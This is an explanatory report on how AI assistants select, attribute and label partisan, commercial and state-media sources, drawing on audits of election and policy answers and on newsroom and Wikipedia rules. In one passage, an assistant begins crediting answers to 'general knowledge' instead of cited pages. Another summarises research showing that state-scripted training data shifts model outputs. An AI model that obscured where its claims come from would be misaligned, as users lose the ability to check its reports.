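# How AI assistants should represent partisan sources on contested policy questions

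## How does an assistant turn partisan pages into an answer?

Someone who asks an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok whether the government should raise the minimum wage gets back a few paragraphs, often with links, which the assistant may have just put together from web pages. On a disputed policy like this, many of those pages come from parties, campaign groups, think tanks, trade associations, unions and governments. Their material is usually free and full of numbers, and much of it is meant to win readers over to one side. So the companies that build assistants have to decide whether the assistant names these publishers, what it tells readers about their interests, how far it relies on their figures and how much room it gives their opponents.

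These decisions affect many people. The Pew Research Center, which takes no policy positions, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), says that 49% of adults use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information and 13% use them to get news. Sixty percent read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which raise the same problem.

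Figures for political use are much less firm. Between 8% and 40% of US adults have used AI for election information, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton research group. The group attributes the low figure to Pew and the high one to the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, and says the gap comes from how the surveys ask the question. Worldwide, 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), though only 1% call AI their main source. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a news source is.

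### What makes a source partisan

The minimum wage is a contested question because informed people disagree about it for reasons that evidence has not settled, or cannot settle because their values differ. A partisan source has a stake in one side of the question or a standing commitment to it. Several different kinds of publisher fit this definition.

| Kind of source | What ties it to a side | Example on the minimum wage |
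|---|---|---|
| Party or campaign | It wants votes | A candidate's page of pledges |
| Advocacy organisation | It exists at least partly to promote certain policies | Fight for $15, a US campaign for higher pay |
| Think tank with a declared outlook | It publishes research from a stated political position | The Heritage Foundation (conservative) or the Center for American Progress (progressive) |
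| Industry or union research arm | Its members stand to gain or lose money | Studies from the National Restaurant Association or the AFL-CIO, the US union federation |
| Opinion outlet | It publishes argument from a known viewpoint | The editorial page of *The Wall Street Journal* |
| State media | A government owns, funds or steers it | RT, the Russian state broadcaster, on low pay in America |
| Site that hides its owner | The reader cannot tell | A "wage facts" site that an employers' lobby quietly pays for |

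The kinds overlap (many think tanks are also advocacy organisations), and a careless category can hide what a reader needs to know. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a study of how well models check politicians' claims, sorted the sites that models cited into seven classes. One class, "research organizations", included think tanks, policy institutes and international bodies. That is reasonable for counting citations, but as a description for readers it would put the Heritage Foundation and the OECD in the same category.

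State media vary just as much. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for everything from the BBC, whose editors are independent, to RT. It relies on the State Media Monitor database, which assigns each outlet one of seven levels of control based on its funding, its ownership and who controls its editing. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58% of the English-language pages from American state media in the collection count as controlled, whereas all of them would have counted as independent under the older label.

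Partisan sources can be reliable. A union may have the best available count of what its members earn, and a trade association can copy an official statistic without error. A stake in an issue affects which facts a source publishes more predictably than whether those facts are accurate. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, scores how well a source's purpose fits the user's question. An encyclopedia scores 5 on a simple factual question. A promotional page scores 1, even when its facts are accurate, because its publisher has a reason to pick the favourable ones. An opinion piece also scores 1 on a factual question, but 5 when the user wants an opinion. The concern about selection is sound, though the bottom score for promotional pages seems harsh, since a company's own site is a fine place to find its address.

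A source can be partisan on one question and not on another. The National Restaurant Association has a side on the minimum wage but not on how cold a fridge should be. The BBC has no obvious stake in American pay, but it has a very large one in the future of the British licence fee. The same applies to research on assistants. In EBU (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 assistant answers and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Those broadcasters compete with assistants for an audience, so the union is a partisan source on this question, though its figure may still be right.

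### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Should the federal minimum wage go up?" A report on the web from the Larkfield Institute, a fictional policy group funded by restaurant chains, estimates that a minimum of $17 an hour "could cost up to 400,000 jobs". The report goes through six steps before it reaches the user as part of an answer, and the institute's name, the uncertainty in its estimate and its restaurant funding can each be lost along the way.

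Before an assistant searches for anything, its language model already contains a good deal of information about the minimum wage. The model learned by predicting text from enormous collections of web pages, a process that preserves wording and associations far better than who published what. The clearest evidence that interested parties influence models through this text concerns governments. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in one large training collection matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, commercial models completed it 3 to 10% of the time. The team then trained an open model further on such text. After training on as few as 6,400 documents,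 its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

Those audits used models from 2023 and 2024. A co-author, Solomon Messing, reran them on current models and reported on his site, solomonmg, that the core findings hold and that newer models have memorised considerably more. (Messing has declared financial interests in several AI companies and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind, ties that are unlikely to bias him towards this result.) Models could presumably memorise a think tank's slogan in the same way if hundreds of sites repeat it, though these experiments did not test that. Crawlers' access to sites matters too. State media make up well under 1% of English web crawls, but Li and colleagues found that, within that portion, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The steep rise at the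 end came mostly because independent publishers had begun to block the crawlers.

Next the assistant writes its searches. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after looking at the results. It may also draw on what it has saved about the user. The wording of a query matters politically. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) tested six retrievers, the programs that match a query to pages, on about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. They wrote 3,723 pairs of queries. Both queries in a pair covered the same story from the same angle, but one had a left-wing slant and the other a right-wing slant. One left-wing query asked whether a $10.10 minimum wage was a fair way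 to reduce inequality and lift nearly a million people out of poverty. The matching right-wing query asked whether the same policy spread job losses unfairly, eliminating about 500,000 positions. Both estimates came from the same Congressional Budget Office report.

For each query the team took the top *k* articles and computed

lean = (R − L) / k

where R and L count the right-leaning and left-leaning articles, so that +1 means an entirely right-leaning set and −1 an entirely left-leaning one. With every retriever, the right-wing queries brought back a more right-leaning set than their left-wing partners did. Real questions from Reddit showed the same pattern. The experiment covered retrievers on their own, so it leaves open whether an assistant's rewriting washes the user's slant out of the query or adds to it. Still, a user who asks about lost jobs is likelier to meet the Larkfield report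 than one who asks about poverty.

Retrieval consists of searching for pages and choosing which to read, and what an assistant reads can change what it concludes. Li and colleagues put 720 queries about 251 disputed territories to four older models and varied the pages the models could consult. Retrieving a country's state media shifted answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when the pages came from its English-language outlets, which are aimed at foreigners. Agreement with Wikipedia's account of who holds each territory fell in 8 of 16 state-media settings and rose in 2. When the models read Wikipedia instead, agreement rose in 7 of 8 settings, but this result is less impressive because Wikipedia was also the standard for scoring the answers. Pooling the state media of all the rival claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but those answers agreed least with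 Wikipedia.

When pages conflict, the assistant has to keep some claims and drop others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly downloadable models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and products, then measured how far each model's choice shifted when they added invented sources. The models gave most weight to government bodies, then newspapers, and least to private individuals and social media accounts. Yet repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that order. The ranking is sensible for dates of birth, but on the minimum wage, a labour department may answer to a minister who has promised a rise, which would make the source with most weight partisan. The effect of repetition is more worrying, because an assistant may count Larkfield's 400,000 as five separate estimates if four friendly sites copy it.

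The most visible losses occur next, when the assistant words its answer. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) loaded up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok into ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM and checked 40 answers sentence by sentence. The tools rarely invented names or figures. A more common fault was what the paper calls attribution drift, as when a senator's opinion at a hearing was presented as a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. With only 40 answers and one person marking them, the study can't give a reliable error rate, but it does show how the error happens.

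Assistants drop expressions of doubt in much the same way. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues asked five models to rephrase scientific findings and radiology notes while keeping the meaning. Most were one and a half to two times more likely to raise the expressed certainty than to lower it. Two of the models changed the certainty in about three quarters of cases when asked to write up a finding as *The New York Times* might. Policy reports are a different genre, but "could cost up to 400,000 jobs" is the sort of phrase that could lose its hedges.

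An assistant's answers can differ in emphasis even when they cite similar sources. Just before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same political questions from their own accounts with the memory feature on and off. In a preliminary analysis, turning memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by a small amount, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no substantial difference in the sources cited and attribute the slant to what the answers emphasized.

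Citations come last, as links to the pages behind each statement. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that the news outlets among 366,000 citations leaned left. Links can be wrong, as OpenAI warns. Even when a link is correct, readers have to find out for themselves who runs the site, and the format does little to encourage that. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) contrasts the old list of links to browse with a finished summary and a few embedded references. In 27 countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed, 9% of people use chatbots for news and 4% say they often or always click through to the source, so fewer than half of users say they regularly check.

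### Attributing, labelling and balancing

Suppose all of this has gone badly, and the user reads:

> Raising the federal minimum wage to $17 would cost 400,000 jobs.

There are three separate ways to improve that sentence. Attributing a claim means naming, in the sentence itself, who makes it:

> The Larkfield Institute estimates that raising the federal minimum wage to $17 would cost 400,000 jobs.

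Now the number belongs to somebody. But a reader who has never heard of Larkfield (everyone, in this case) might take it for a university department. Labelling a source means describing its politics, funding, ownership or reliability alongside its name, and an answer can do that in the citation while the claim stays as it was:

> Raising the federal minimum wage to $17 would cost 400,000 jobs. (Source: Larkfield Institute, a policy group that restaurant chains fund.)

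Here the reader learns about the restaurant money, yet the assistant still asserts the job losses as fact. Balancing means setting the claim against what other sources find:

> Estimates of the jobs that a $17 federal minimum wage would cost range from almost none to 400,000.

This version no longer presents one estimate as settled, but it does not name the sources, so the reader cannot tell that the highest estimate comes from an industry with a financial stake in wages. Balancing also does not require giving each side equal space, and some questions do not call for balancing.

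The three also differ in how much work they take. Attribution is easy because the publisher's name is nearly always on the page. A label often needs a second search, since few groups list their donors beside their findings and some sites deliberately hide their owners. Balance depends on what the assistant retrieves. If every query was about lost jobs, the assistant may never have read a study that found no job losses.

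## How often do assistants cite partisan sources, and do they say so?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put election questions to seven chatbots and published the results in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan website styled as a local newspaper. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Most audits only count which sites assistants cite, so a figure for how often assistants disclose that a site is partisan is unusual.

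### Partisan sites that look like local papers

Two partisan sites have names that sound like local newspapers. American Independent Media, a progressive publisher, is behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local paper, traced both in August and said it had no connection with The Alaska Independent. An assistant that writes "according to The Alaska Independent" has attributed its claim, but the name suggests a newsroom in Alaska, so the attribution may mislead more than it informs. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text.

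NewsGuard picked twelve sites, six on the left and six on the right, and used election prompts that involved them, so the 48.2% doesn't estimate what ordinary voters see. This selection suggests that the prompts covered topics on which the sites were active. If so, the audit measured how easily such a site gets into an answer when it has relevant material. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* similarly defends using leading and even malicious prompts in the company's regular audits of false claims, as a test of models where the stakes are highest. That is a fair way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't measure well how common they are.

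ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 54.2%, Claude in 50%, Gemini in 41.7%, Meta AI in 37.5% and Grok in 29.2%. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so one answer changes its percentage by about four points, which is the entire gap between Copilot and Claude. The gap between ChatGPT (17 answers) and Grok (7) is harder to attribute to chance.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. This is plausible, since even a politically neutral search tool would find more pages from the side that publishes more, even if both sides had the same number of sites. But NewsGuard offered this explanation after the fact, and testing it would have required matching the supply of articles on each side, as Tang and colleagues did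 in their retrieval experiment. The two shares add up to exactly the overall 48.2%, so it seems that no answer drew on lookalike sites from both camps.

NewsGuard has a financial interest in the audit's result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and an audit that finds almost no warnings helps promote the extension. This interest matters more for the choice of sites and prompts than for the count of warnings, because anyone with the answers can check whether they contain a warning.

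Reporters have found similar results by asking chatbots their own questions. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up these sites, which were of unknown origin and covered key House races, while Google's products did not promote them. *The Washington Post* found the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built to influence chatbots, in 22% of ChatGPT's election answers and 75% of Copilot's, as quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026).

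### Each assistant has its own reading list

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) is a much larger study that started with a question a voter might ask rather than with a suspect site. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race each day. When two models got the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than a tenth of their sources.

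OpenAI's GPT took around a quarter of its citations from government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth from the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, taking more than half of its citations from news and also relying on Wikipedia and polls. The difference began with what the models searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls. Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and *The New York Times* for Grok.

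A count of partisan pages cannot by itself show which assistant's list of sources serves a voter better. GPT would look much worse than Claude on such a count because it cites more campaign sites, which are as partisan as a source can be. But a candidate's own site is the best evidence of what the candidate promises, so Claude's list, which has fewer partisan pages, probably also has less about what anyone would do in office.

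Assistants can rely heavily on official pages overall and still leave them out of individual answers. *AI and Elections*, published by States United, an advocacy organisation that works with state officials on elections, reports that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its responses to voters' questions, and Google's AI did so in 55.6%. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of the 3,481 links in that study. States United presumably wants voters to use state websites, but that preference is hard to dispute for questions about where and when to vote.

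Miyazaki and Thompson write for a reader-supported newsletter and have no evident stake in which outlets get cited. Their study's main limit is that they asked only one question, which was about races rather than policies. Still, the small overlap means that auditors in this field can infer very little about one assistant from a result for another, and an average across several may not be accurate for any of them.

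### The slant and quality of cited outlets

Election audits don't show what assistants cite the rest of the time. Yang found that the news outlets they cite lean left, using 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 on a site where people compare two AI answers and choose the better one. The citations in those answers came from models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and 9% were to news outlets. Yang used Twitter accounts matched to voter registrations to score each outlet from −1 (mostly Democrats share its links) to +1 (mostly Republicans do). Outlets below −0.33 count as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. The table gives each group's share of news citations.

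| Provider | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality | The 20 most-cited outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% | 67.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% | 28.5% |

Most citations went to outlets in the centre; Reuters alone had 22.8% of OpenAI's. Among the rest, citations to left-leaning outlets far outnumbered those to right-leaning ones, by close to fifty to one for OpenAI. Some of this imbalance arises because the score depends on which Americans share an outlet's links, so Sina (a Chinese web portal), RBC (a Russian business site), *Le Monde* and *El País* all count as left-leaning. Excluding foreign outlets would shrink the left-leaning share somewhat, but it would not raise the right-leaning share, which is very small.

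The quality scores are also hard to interpret because they draw partly on NewsGuard's ratings, which many American conservatives dispute. If the ratings are right, assistants cite few right-leaning outlets partly because they select reliable ones, but if the ratings are unfair to conservative outlets, selecting for "quality" carries that slant into the answers. Yang's data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether the tilt begins in the model, the search engine or the outlets' decisions to block AI crawlers. Earlier audits of ordinary Google search also found a left-leaning tilt.

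In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, answer length significantly affected which answer users preferred, but the slant and quality of the outlets did not. These preferences gave developers no reason to change which outlets their assistants cite.

For policy questions, though, the biggest limit is that Yang gave no political score to the other 91% of citations. Think tanks, trade associations and campaign groups went mostly unscored because they mostly aren't on lists of news outlets. An assistant could have relied on restaurant lobbyists for every answer about wages without changing any figure in the table. Most of the questions were also about other subjects, such as technology and entertainment.

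Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which Bloomberg covered in May 2026 in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), deals more directly with policy. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems with its own proprietary judges, put 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and consumer questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The judges were AI models, which Forum AI adjusted until they agreed 86% of the time with a panel that included former cabinet officials, economists and journalists from both parties.

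More than 45% of the responses cited at least one commercial source, including 74% of Grok's and 56% of ChatGPT's. The category includes retailers, investment banks, consulting firms and ratings agencies, and many of those citations are presumably harmless, but a few plainly are not. On a question about how liberals view gun regulation, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition shop whose blog is called "Resistance Library". Better answers to the same question used Pew and Gallup polls and court documents. Such cases matter on contested questions because a seller with a stake in the law is supplying the evidence about its opponents. Rating sources on a left-to-right scale would miss that commercial interest.

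Forum AI's best-known finding is that 90% of answers about elections were flawed. An answer could count as flawed because of a factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source, so the figure is weak evidence about sources alone. The company also hopes to become the standard infrastructure for assessing AI on news, and a high failure rate makes its services look necessary. Its counts of cited outlets depend less on the judges' opinions than its neutrality scores do. Almost a quarter of the responses failed on neutrality.

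### State media

About 15% of responses in the Forum AI study cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. On foreign policy, the share was 35% overall and 51% for ChatGPT. Some citations are hard to explain, such as Claude citing *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese state tabloid, on the United States' form of government, and ChatGPT using RT to explain why the American left criticises Donald Trump.

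The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute with hawkish views on Iran, Russia and China, got a higher figure. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind 2026) reports that 57% of responses cited "state-aligned propaganda". In October and November 2025, FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. It wrote neutral questions and two slanted versions, one favouring each side, so about two-thirds of the prompts were loaded. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources."

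The 57% figure depends heavily on which sources FDD put on its list. The list includes Al Jazeera, which Qatar's government largely funds and which appeared in answers to 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza. FDD calls the network propaganda; others regard it as a serious news organisation that goes easy on Qatar. Also listed are the *South China Morning Post*, Singapore's Channel News Asia, and official sites such as the Kremlin's and those of Chinese embassies. The Kremlin's site is an appropriate source for one of the neutral questions, "What are Russia's stated justifications for the invasion?" FDD campaigns for tougher federal purchasing rules on AI and for developers to rank such outlets lower in their results, and it is itself a partisan source on how to classify Al Jazeera.

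Some of its findings hold despite all these objections. The Russian news agency TASS and Pravda, a network of fraudulent portals that recycles Russian state stories, appeared in citations for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda on casualty figures, though a Google search for the same question returned no Pravda page in its first 100 results.

FDD also tested whether models could have warned the reader, by giving several of them the study's full list of outlets and asking which were state-aligned. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and WAFA, the Palestinian Authority's news agency, and it added Prensa Latina, Cuba's agency, which was not on the list. If a model cannot reliably identify Press TV when asked directly, a missing label in an ordinary answer may result from failure to recognize the outlet as state-aligned as much as from any policy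 of not labeling sources. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Five months after the memo, NPR and NewsGuard published much more reassuring results in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR compared the results with four search engines. To count as a debunking, a response had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than the search engines' first pages of links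 did. For the most part, AI answers cited state media at about the same rate as those links.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from what they counted. An answer that links to TASS and explains that TASS is wrong adds to FDD's total but passes NPR's test. The questions matter too. FDD asked about whole wars, where state outlets publish constantly and official positions are part of the subject, while NPR asked about particular lies that fact-checkers had already examined. Morgan Wack, a researcher NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give false information more often when questionable pages are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, so stories with good rebuttals are a fairly easy test. NPR took its list of state media from outside databases, whereas FDD's own experts compiled theirs. NPR also used search engines as a systematic baseline and tested models at least eight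 months newer than FDD's.

The results may also depend on how auditors reach the models. When FDD repeated its questions through the programming interface that software developers use, it got far fewer state-aligned citations than in the ordinary chat window. Citations of Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45% of the Gaza questions, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2. Siskind could not explain the gap. Readers should be careful with any large automated study, because it may well describe a product that ordinary users never see.

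In NPR's results, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This suggests that such pages can do harm once an assistant reads them, although harder questions might produce both the bad sources and the bad answers. The assistants warned about sources inconsistently. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and did not express doubt until the sixth paragraph. NewsGuard's commercial interest applies here too, but a test that chatbots mostly pass does not obviously help it sell warnings.

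### Unsupported citations and opinions stated as fact

Knowing which outlet an assistant cites is of limited use if the outlet never made the claim. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the EBU and BBC, found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. These included citations that did not support the sentence, missing sources, and sourcing claims that nobody could verify. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025, and assessed 2,709 answers. Gemini accounted for much of the overall rate, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

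When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as if it were reporting and attributed a serious claim about Musk's appeal to extremists to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Although Gemini named a source, a reader who followed the citations would not have learned whose opinion it was.

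The journalists also marked whether each answer separated opinion from fact. Serious failures to do so were less common than faulty sourcing, factual errors (20% of answers) or missing context (14%). They may be more common on disputed subjects, where there is more opinion to mistake for fact. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had significant problems, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. "Should the minimum wage go up?" seems much more similar to the Orbán question than to the World Cup one.

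The study's design tends to make the assistants look bad, because testers asked them to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave them extra chances to misquote it, and the broadcaster's journalists marked the answers. Even so, when the BBC compared only its own two rounds of testing, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within months. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

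More recent work suggests that accuracy has improved much faster than the handling of sources. *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, reports that the strongest of six chatbots scored 94 to 96% on multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC stories, but it describes the choice of sources as opaque. In Britain, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers to 22 of them, some on policy matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive questions, but they were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims. Full Fact argues for outside scrutiny of AI companies and provides some of it, so it too has a reason to find faults.

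### What a count of citations leaves out

An assistant can use a partisan source well, for example by writing that the restaurant industry, which would pay the higher wages, expects heavy job losses, and linking to the industry's report. In most of these audits, that sentence would count the same as one that states the job losses as fact. Siskind noticed that answers were often more balanced than the articles they linked to. ChatGPT once wrote that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of Gaza and cited an Al Jazeera headline that put 70% of the territory in no-go zones. She considers this a danger because readers who click the link see the stronger claim. It is a bad citation, but the milder figure may also mean that ChatGPT did not simply accept Al Jazeera's claim.

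A low count of partisan citations can also be a problem. Partway through FDD's study, Claude began to credit some answers to "general knowledge" or "training data" instead of to particular pages. That change would lower its count, but readers would know less about where the claims came from.

Elections are also an unusual subject to generalise from, because many of a voter's questions have an official answer and developers have good reason to take special care over them. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on election prompts were independent sites, mainly news outlets, compared with 41% across all the prompts Evertune ran in July. The comparison is weak, because Evertune has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose sources and its ordinary prompts may be mostly about products, but the difference is in the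 expected direction. Contested policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, have no official answer. None of these audits reports how often an assistant cites think tanks, unions or employers on such questions, or how often it mentions who funds them.

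## How do newsrooms and Wikipedia name a source that has a side?

Newsrooms and Wikipedia have rules for quoting think tanks and lobby groups. Both want readers to know who is making a disputed claim, but they differ over what else to tell readers about the speaker. News editors usually want a few words about a group's politics or funding, while Wikipedia's editors often give only the name, with a link to an article about the group.

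### What newsrooms tell reporters to disclose

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), a US association, has one of the broadest rules. In its voluntary code of ethics, SPJ (2014), it asks reporters to identify sources clearly so that the public can judge their reliability and motives. The fictional Larkfield Institute's restaurant funding, for example, gives it a motive to find job losses, but that doesn't settle whether its research is reliable. Members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% in favour. The changes cover source transparency and machine-generated content, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

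Under pressure, the BBC adopted a rule specifically about think tanks. DeSmog's *BBC Updates Editorial Guidelines to Improve Scrutiny of Thinktank Pundits* (2019) reports that the broadcaster added think tanks to the groups its presenters and producers should not assume are unbiased. DeSmog had an interest in the change because it investigates opponents of climate policy, many of whom work at think tanks. Under the 2019 guidelines, information about contributors' affiliations, funding and viewpoints "should be made available" to the audience when relevant.

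The draft of the next edition was softer and left more to the producer. *Outside the system* (2024), a Byline Times article critical of the BBC's approach to impartiality, quotes the draft as saying that with charities, think tanks or universities, "it may be necessary, when relevant" to give such information. The change is slightly odd because the same edition moved impartiality ahead of accuracy in its running order, as Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports. The new guidelines took effect in September 2025.

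NPR, the US public radio network, has looked more closely at funding. In August 2016 its standards editor, Mark Memmott, told reporters to ask experts who funds their work, who paid for the study, whether their organisation takes money from anyone with an interest in the issue, and whether it lobbies. Under the guidance, a refusal to answer is "a red flag". *Can we see some ID*, a 2017 column from NPR's ombudsman's office, explains that the guidance followed a dispute over the Ploughshares Fund, which had financed a network of groups that supported the Iran nuclear deal and had given money to NPR. The office concluded that the fund had not swayed NPR's reporting, but that listeners had learned too little about the fund's ties to several experts on air.

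The same column argues that "liberal" or "conservative" often tells listeners very little. NPR had introduced Stephen Moore as someone from the Heritage Foundation who advised Republicans on economic policy. The column objected that Moore was commenting on Donald Trump's tax and budget plans, had advised Trump, and worked for a foundation that by his own account had shaped parts of the budget. Calling Heritage conservative would not have told listeners any of this. An assistant that gives every think tank a one-word political label would likewise fail to tell users about such ties.

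Reuters also wants context, but it is more wary of adjectives. Reuters' *Standards & Values* asks journalists to give as much detail as they can about their sources and to attribute outside material so that customers can assess its reliability. For example, footage from a campaign group should be labelled "Greenpeace Video", because "handout" would hide where it came from. Journalists should also avoid verbs that take sides, such as "insists" or "refute". For violent attacks, the handbook recommends specific words like "bomber" and "gunman", so that readers can judge for themselves. David Schlesinger, then editor-in-chief, said in The Baron's *Reuters complete handbook of journalism goes online* (2009) that governments had often criticised Reuters for quoting their views of an incident instead of labelling it itself. These general standards have no separate rule for think tanks, but the same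 approach would favour "funded by restaurant chains" over "pro-business".

All of these rules assume that a source's name is informative. The Associated Press would ideally attribute everything to named people who could be held accountable for it (*When is it OK to use anonymous sources*). NPR won't use a pseudonym even for a source who needs protection, because pseudonyms "are made up" (*Who said that?*, 2025). But organisations can choose names that reveal almost as little as a pseudonym. Alicia Shepard, then NPR's ombudsman, gave the example of Americans for Prosperity ("Who wouldn't be for that?") in NPR's *What to Think about Think Tanks?* (2011). The billionaire Koch brothers formed the group, and one of its staff described part of its mission as taking the unions "out at the knees".

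### What Wikipedia asks of its editors

Wikipedia's rules, which its volunteer editors write, do not require a reliable source to be neutral. If they did, editors would have very little to cite on contested subjects such as abortion or gun control. Editors must instead judge whether the publisher checks its facts and whether it is a good source for the particular claim.

Editors should attribute opinions and seriously disputed claims in the text, because an unattributed sentence appears in what editors call "Wikipedia's voice", as the encyclopedia's own claim. A footnote doesn't change that, so an editor who used Larkfield's estimate of 400,000 lost jobs would have to name Larkfield in the sentence.

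The opposite mistake is to attribute a plain fact. Wikipedia's guidance gives the example of a sentence that credits *The New York Times* for reporting that the sun will set in the west this evening. Attributing a claim suggests that others might dispute it. "According to the Heritage Foundation, the federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 in 2009" is accurate but misleading, because nobody disputes the increase. Assistants may be especially prone to this error, because developers worried about political bias could train them to attribute everything.

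Under another Wikipedia guideline, editors should avoid value-laden labels such as "cult", "racist", "terrorist" and "freedom fighter" unless reliable sources widely use them about the subject, in which case editors should say who uses them. The purpose is to keep editors from settling a moral argument through their choice of words. Wikipedia's advice on verbs is similar to Reuters', which treats "said" as safe and "claimed" as hinting at doubt.

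AP's ideal and Wikipedia's rule on plain facts differ mostly because the two publish different things. A news agency reports new information, so readers need to know who vouches for it. An encyclopedia mostly repeats what is well established. An assistant does both, sometimes in one paragraph, so it needs to attribute this morning's jobs estimate but not the current legal minimum wage.

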